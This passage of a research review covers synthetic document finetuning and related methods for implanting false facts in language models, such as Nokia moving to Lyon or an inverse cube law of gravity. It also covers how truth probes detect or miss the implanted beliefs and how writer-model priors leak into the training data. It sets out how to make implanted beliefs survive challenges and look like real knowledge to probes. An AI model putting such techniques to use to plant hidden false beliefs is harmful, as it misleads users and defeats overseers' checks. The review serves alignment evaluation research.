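Slocum and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B on one false fact at a time and gave it the same tests as the prompted models. The trained model also used most of the facts in indirect tasks, but unlike the prompted models, it usually kept a fact when challenged. When told that it had been finetuned on something false and should answer from first principles, it agreed with the false facts only slightly less.

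Longer reasoning didn't help the model find the errors either. The researchers trained Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, on six of the facts and had it think for up to about 1,200 tokens before answering. It switched between the false and true versions partway through its reasoning in at most 10 percent of cases. The low rate may result more from how developers train reasoning models than from belief, since that training may give models little practice in questioning what they already believe.

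Egregiously false facts were the method's main weakness. A model trained on the inverse cube law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but recognised it as false when asked to critique a text that stated it. Wang and colleagues saw the same inconsistency in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which calculation problems alone would not have revealed. The model rejected the law when shown descriptions of both versions.

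#### Reasoning from the fact or remembering the documents

One of the transcripts shows how hard it can be to separate the two. The false fact is that traders unconsciously place orders at prices set by ratios from the Fibonacci sequence, and the universe context credits the discovery to a made-up researcher, Elena Marconi. When asked to improve a trading algorithm, the trained model cited Marconi's 2018 research and built the effect into its code. It clearly applied the fact to a new task, but the researcher's name, the date and the price levels all come from the universe context, and the request mentions that traders seem to cluster orders around certain percentage levels.

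The variety of the documents raises a similar doubt. Slocum and colleagues kept the total at 40,000 documents but varied the number of prompts used to generate them. More variety had little effect on answers to direct questions but greatly improved answers to indirect ones. They conclude that varied documents force the model to connect the fact with the rest of its knowledge. That may be right, but varied documents are also more likely to state the consequences that the indirect questions ask about. For example, one test question is about safety rules in bakery kitchens, and a set that includes a manual for commercial bakeries may well cover oven safety at 450°F.

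To distinguish between these explanations, researchers could remove every document that states a tested consequence and train again. If the model still gives the expected answer, it probably inferred the consequence or would have given the same answer without the training. Testing the model before training helps to tell which.

### Which documents work best

To find out what makes documents effective, Slocum and colleagues started with a poor set that contained contradictions, vague references to the fact and placeholders such as "[Name Here]". They had Claude revise one feature at a time. Making the documents consistent with the universe context and restating its content more clearly both helped a lot, while making the documents more realistic helped much less.

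Models learned the facts about equally well whether the documents cited famous institutions, invented ones or none. Llama 3.3 70B rated many of the documents as obviously machine-written but still learned from them. When every document began with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make a model believe something false, belief fell only for the egregious facts.

Training the model to pretend did prevent learning. Slocum and colleagues finetuned it on conversations with a system prompt that listed the false facts and told the model to act as if they were true. Once they removed the prompt, the model no longer treated the facts as true. They suspect that the training changed how the model plays a role but not how it ordinarily answers.

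These results suggest that, in the Nokia case, 40,000 plain documents that agree with one another would work better than fewer, polished news stories, but they would also repeat every guess in the universe context.

### What truth probes can and can't show

Slocum and colleagues also tested the trained models' activations with two kinds of probe. The *standard* probes are those they used on prompted facts, while the *adversarial* probes are also trained on implanted facts.

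The standard probes gave much the same result as they had with prompting. For most facts outside the egregious class, they classified the false version as true and the true version as false.

The adversarial probes detected implanted falsehoods more reliably. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B and included another 20 facts without implanting them. They trained each probe on 59 of these 60 topics and tested it on the one left out. The probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods but failed on all the after-cutoff facts and on three of the five before-cutoff ones, which the model apparently represented much like real knowledge.

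The facts that passed this test were also the most plausible before training. The untrained model already leaned towards many of the false after-cutoff versions, so some of the resemblance to real knowledge may predate the training. Running the same probe on a model without the implanted facts would show how much the training added.

A probe that detects a false fact may be detecting the style of the model that wrote the training documents. Slocum and colleagues found that their synthetic documents used words of surprise far more often than web text did. One of the adversarial probes seemed to rely partly on how normal a statement was, and they suspect it was detecting this wording. When asked whether they had any surprising beliefs, the trained models often named the implanted fact.

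This happened because the fact was unlikely under the writer model's prior. The writer model's articles therefore presented the fact as odd, and the reader model learned from them to treat it as odd. Slocum and colleagues advise researchers to keep the writer model from calling the fact surprising, so documents about Nokia should report the move without words like "stunning" or "unexpected".

### Training on questions the model asks itself

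Park and colleagues tried to close the gap between prompting and finetuning in New News without a separate writer model. They gave the reader model the news in its prompt, had it generate training text, and finetuned it on that text. They compared paraphrases of the news, lists of its implications, and questions with answers. In the question-and-answer method, which they call Self-QA, the model writes questions related to the news, then answers each one in a new conversation that includes the news. The training examples contain only the questions and answers.

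Self-QA worked best. With it, the larger Qwen 2.5 models were nearly as accurate in mathematics and coding as they were with the news in the prompt. Paraphrases were largely ineffective in the 14-billion-parameter model, so training a model to use a fact seems to help more than repeating the fact in different words.

#### Why the news shouldn't come before the answers

Park and colleagues then repeated the training with one change, placing a short exchange that contained the news before each question and answer. Models of every size learned almost nothing, an effect the researchers call *contextual shadowing*.

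The likely cause is how finetuning works. For each word, the training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct word, and a low loss leaves little to correct. Suppose, for illustration, that a model gives "28" a probability of 5 percent when asked for the addiplication of 3 and 4, and 95 percent when it has just read the definition:

loss without the news = −log 0.05 ≈ 3.0

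loss with the news = −log 0.95 ≈ 0.05

With the definition in view, the model already predicts the answer, so training barely changes its weights.

News articles usually report an event in the first paragraph and its consequences further down. The opening makes the consequences easier to predict, so a model trained on whole articles may learn less about them than the amount of text suggests. The model would then pick up fewer predictable guesses from the articles, but it would also learn equally less about real implications.

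Self-QA removes the writer model's assumptions but not the reader model's. If a model reads that Nokia has moved and writes a training example in which the unions are furious, finetuning on that example makes its guess more like a stored fact. Park and colleagues' questions about addiplication avoid this problem because the definition determines the answer.

They also found that finetuning sometimes made models worse at using the same news when it was in the prompt, though longer training often restored the ability. A comparison of training with prompting should therefore test prompting on a copy of the model that hasn't been finetuned on the news.

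### Background stories and multi-hop practice

*Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues, 2026) combines a news article with this kind of practice. Gemini 3 writes one short news story per fact. In one, Google makes New York its headquarters "to better align with financial and advertising markets", and its Mountain View campus becomes a technology hub. The reader model then writes dozens of multi-hop questions that depend on the new fact.

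Two copies of the reader model answer the questions. The *teacher* has the story in its prompt. The *student* usually doesn't, and training makes its answers more like the teacher's by reducing

sum over responses r of p(r | c, q) × log [ p(r | c, q) / p′(r | q) ]

where c is the story, q the question, p the teacher's probability and p′ the student's. Before training, the two copies are the same model, so this is the persuasion score of the story. Training reduces it by moving the answers without the story towards the answers with it.

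This training therefore also passes on shifts in the teacher's answers that the new fact didn't cause. If a sentence about angry unions makes the teacher answer "worse", the student learns to answer "worse" without having seen that sentence. But the student learns mainly what shows up in the teacher's answers, so researchers have more control over what it stores than when they train on the full text. A detail such as the future of the Mountain View campus should have little effect on the student unless a question touches on it.

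The table shows accuracy on multi-hop questions for Qwen3-32B when it reasons step by step. The realistic updates are changes such as a new head of government with an invented name. The contradictory edits come from MQuAKE-CF.

| Training | Realistic updates | Realistic, needing two or three new facts | Contradictory edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary finetuning on direct questions | 83.5% | 37.5% | 27.1% |
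| Teacher's final answers to direct questions | 92.0% | 84.4% | 41.8% |
| Teacher's final answers to multi-hop questions | 94.4% | 99.0% | 43.6% |
| Teacher's reasoning and answers to multi-hop questions | 89.8% | 58.3% | 83.0% |

Practice on multi-hop questions helped most when the student model had to combine several new facts. When a new fact contradicted what the student had learned before, it also had to learn the teacher's reasoning. A student that had not done so was 89.0 percent accurate when it answered immediately, but 43.6 percent accurate when it reasoned first. In one example, it recalled the implanted marriage of Harry Kendall Thaw, labelled it "fictional" in its reasoning and reverted to what it had learned before. Slocum and colleagues saw few such reversals, but they used 40,000 documents for each fact.

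Replacing the stories with bare facts lowered the scores. Gao and colleagues found that the teacher was sceptical of bare facts and wrote in its reasoning that it had to go along with the user's claim. The student then learned to treat the facts as temporary assumptions.

Guessing from priors is a smaller concern here than in most of these experiments. No model can guess that an invented politician called Eleanor Sterling leads the United Kingdom, and the remaining links are real facts, such as which country Stonehenge is in. The training questions resemble the test questions, so some of the gain may come from practice with the format, although rewording the test questions made little difference.

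### SYNAPSE: articles followed by preferences

For the ParallelEvents benchmark, Zheng and colleagues trained models on 210 articles covering 542 facts, then on about 28,000 questions, each with a better and a worse answer. GPT-4.1 wrote the articles, questions and answers. The better answers include step-by-step reasoning, while the worse ones are outdated claims, fabrications or needless refusals. For unanswerable questions, the better answer is to decline.

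The second stage uses *direct preference optimisation*, which has this loss for each pair:

−log σ( β × log [ p(better) / p₀(better) ] − β × log [ p(worse) / p₀(worse) ] )

Here p is the probability under the model in training, p₀ is the probability under the model before this stage, β is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the better answer gains probability relative to the worse one.

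| Model | Facts in the prompt (average of the methods tested) | SYNAPSE |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.3% | 73.7% |
| Olmo-3 7B | 57.7% | 64.9% |
| Gemma-3 4B | 53.7% | 79.1% |

Ordinary finetuning on the same material averaged only 12 percent. Prompting remained better for single facts, mainly because the trained models did not retain exact numbers, such as a typhoon's wind speed. Adding ten retrieved facts to each question fixed this.

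Training on the events alone damaged other abilities, so Zheng and colleagues added about as many general preference examples from an existing collection. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Test | Before training | Events only | Events and general examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA (facts about real entities) | 33.0% | 26.8% | 31.1% |
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 44.5% | 40.4% | 43.8% |
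| Declining unanswerable questions about the 2030s | 81.0% | 69.0% | 83.3% |

The repair was less complete in Olmo-3 7B, which declined 77.1 percent of the unanswerable questions before training and 65.9 percent after training on both sets. These questions concern a future the model has never read about, so any answer it gives is made up.

For the false MQuAKE edits, examples of unchanged facts limited the damage in a similar way. GWalk, which looks up the edits and puts them in the prompt, scored 67 percent on answers that should stay the same, compared with 52 percent for SYNAPSE, but only 33 percent on answers that should change, compared with SYNAPSE's 77 percent.

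SYNAPSE is the clearest example of a method that may store the writer model's priors, because GPT-4.1 also wrote the reasoning and conclusions that the reader model was trained to prefer. Zheng and colleagues tested types of consequence that the training questions didn't cover, so the reader model wasn't simply repeating those answers, but it could still have learned GPT-4.1's typical predictions about how disasters and elections turn out.

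### One model for any fact in the prompt

Ordinary SDF requires a new set of documents and a new training run for each fact or group of facts. This limits its use in alignment evaluations, where researchers sometimes want to see how a model acts in a situation they can't create. Sutradhar and Roger instead trained one model to accept whatever fact they put in a tagged part of its system prompt.

A basic training example starts with a false fact in the tag, followed by a document that assumes the fact is true. The model learns to predict only the document. Some examples use true facts, so that the model doesn't learn to treat the tag as a sign that the fact is false. Others pair the tag with ordinary requests to which the fact is irrelevant, so that the model learns to leave the fact out of such responses.

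Sutradhar and Roger count a response as a success if it acts on the fact without mentioning the prompt as its source. On simple questions about facts outside the training set, Qwen3-8B's success rate was 0.09 before training, 0.65 after training on 100 facts, and 0.86 after training on 10,000. Adding more documents about the same facts helped much less. In a separate test with 40 training facts, going from 100 to 500 documents per fact raised the rate from 0.28 to 0.32.

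This design puts the fact before the text. That order nearly prevented learning in New News, but here it seems to be an advantage. At the chosen learning rate, the model followed a false fact from its training only when the fact was in the tag. It appears to have learned how to use the tag without storing the individual facts.

The method also keeps the writer model's inferences about a particular fact out of the test, since the reader model was not trained on any documents about that fact. If researchers put Nokia's move in the tag and the reader model describes a union protest, the protest is the reader model's own inference. The reader model's general habits may still come from the writer models. In one response, it cited a made-up authority for the tagged fact and called the true version outdated, much as a model trained on documents about that fact would. The test facts came from the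 same generator as the training facts, and success rates were lower on false facts from two public datasets.

The method worked less well for facts dated after the model's training cutoff. The model had no earlier knowledge of these events, so it tended to attribute them to the prompt, which is where it had learned them. Plausible future events are otherwise the easiest facts to implant, so researchers working with invented news may gain less from this method than they would expect from the 0.86. The model also backed down more often than ordinary SDF models when a user challenged it.

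Sutradhar and Roger added reinforcement learning to reduce the references to the prompt, rewarding the model for acting on the fact without mentioning the tag. The success rate rose and matched ordinary SDF on some tests. They warn that the reinforcement learning trains the model directly on their main measure of belief, which makes a high rate harder to trust.

They therefore looked inside the model with a *Jacobian lens*, which translates activations partway through the network into words. When the original model processed a false fact, words such as "false" and "incorrect" appeared often. In the trained models, these words were about as rare as they were for true facts. This is evidence that the trained models weren't privately rejecting the fact, but weaker evidence that they believed it, because the analysis only counted words related to falsity.

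### Effects on what the model treats as real

Training a model on one subject can make it bring up that subject when asked about something else. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on a false account of how the ALS drug Relyvrio won approval. When trained without the added web pages and the marker, the model mentioned the drug to a user who asked about choosing a career in healthcare policy. The two additions reduced such mentions but didn't eliminate them.

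Finetuning on a narrow subject also leaves traces of that subject in the model's activations. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after such finetuning and found that the differences in activations revealed the subject even on unrelated text. A model trained on thousands of Nokia documents may therefore be more likely to associate Lyon with any company mentioned in a question, whether or not it reasons from the move.

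*What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* reports a trade-off between updating related beliefs and leaving other beliefs unchanged. In the post's example of a related belief, a model trained on the discovery of a new planet might also expect new astronomy textbooks. A 3-billion-parameter model changed its related beliefs in the expected direction, but also changed control beliefs that should have stayed the same. An 8-billion-parameter model kept the control beliefs more stable but didn't always update the related ones.

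Sutradhar and Roger also measured a broader effect, on how well models tell real entities from fictional ones. They gave models the text "Is [name] real or fictional? It is" and recorded the probability that the next word was "real". Their score is the average probability for 24 real entities minus the average for 24 fictional ones, so 1 is perfect discrimination and 0 is none. The fictional names were either famous, like Hogwarts, or newly invented, like the Ondari River. Models trained by ordinary SDF on a single false fact lost this ability, while the prompt-conditioned model kept most of it. None of the models did noticeably worse on standard tests of knowledge, science and arithmetic, so those tests wouldn't have revealed the damage.

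A model may agree that Nokia is in Lyon only because it has become more willing to treat invented things as real. Researchers can check for this by asking about a move that no document mentions, such as Ericsson moving to Turin. If the model accepts that too, its answer about Nokia is poor evidence that it learned the fact.

### A matched training run

The comparison with a matched article also works for training. Researchers can train one copy of the reader model on documents about Nokia's move and another on equally long and varied documents in which Nokia only renews the lease on an office in Lyon. They then ask both copies the same questions with no article in the prompt:

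effect = P(implied answer | trained on the move) − P(implied answer | trained on the lease)

This subtracts what a model learns from reading thousands of documents about Nokia, France and Finnish unions by the same writer model. It doesn't subtract the effect of consequences that appear only in the documents about the move, so researchers still have to search those documents for the union protest. To test whether the model's answer depends on the event itself or on the writer model's account of it, researchers could train a third copy on documents in which the unions welcome the move and no protest appears. An answer that relations have improved would show that this copy learned the account.
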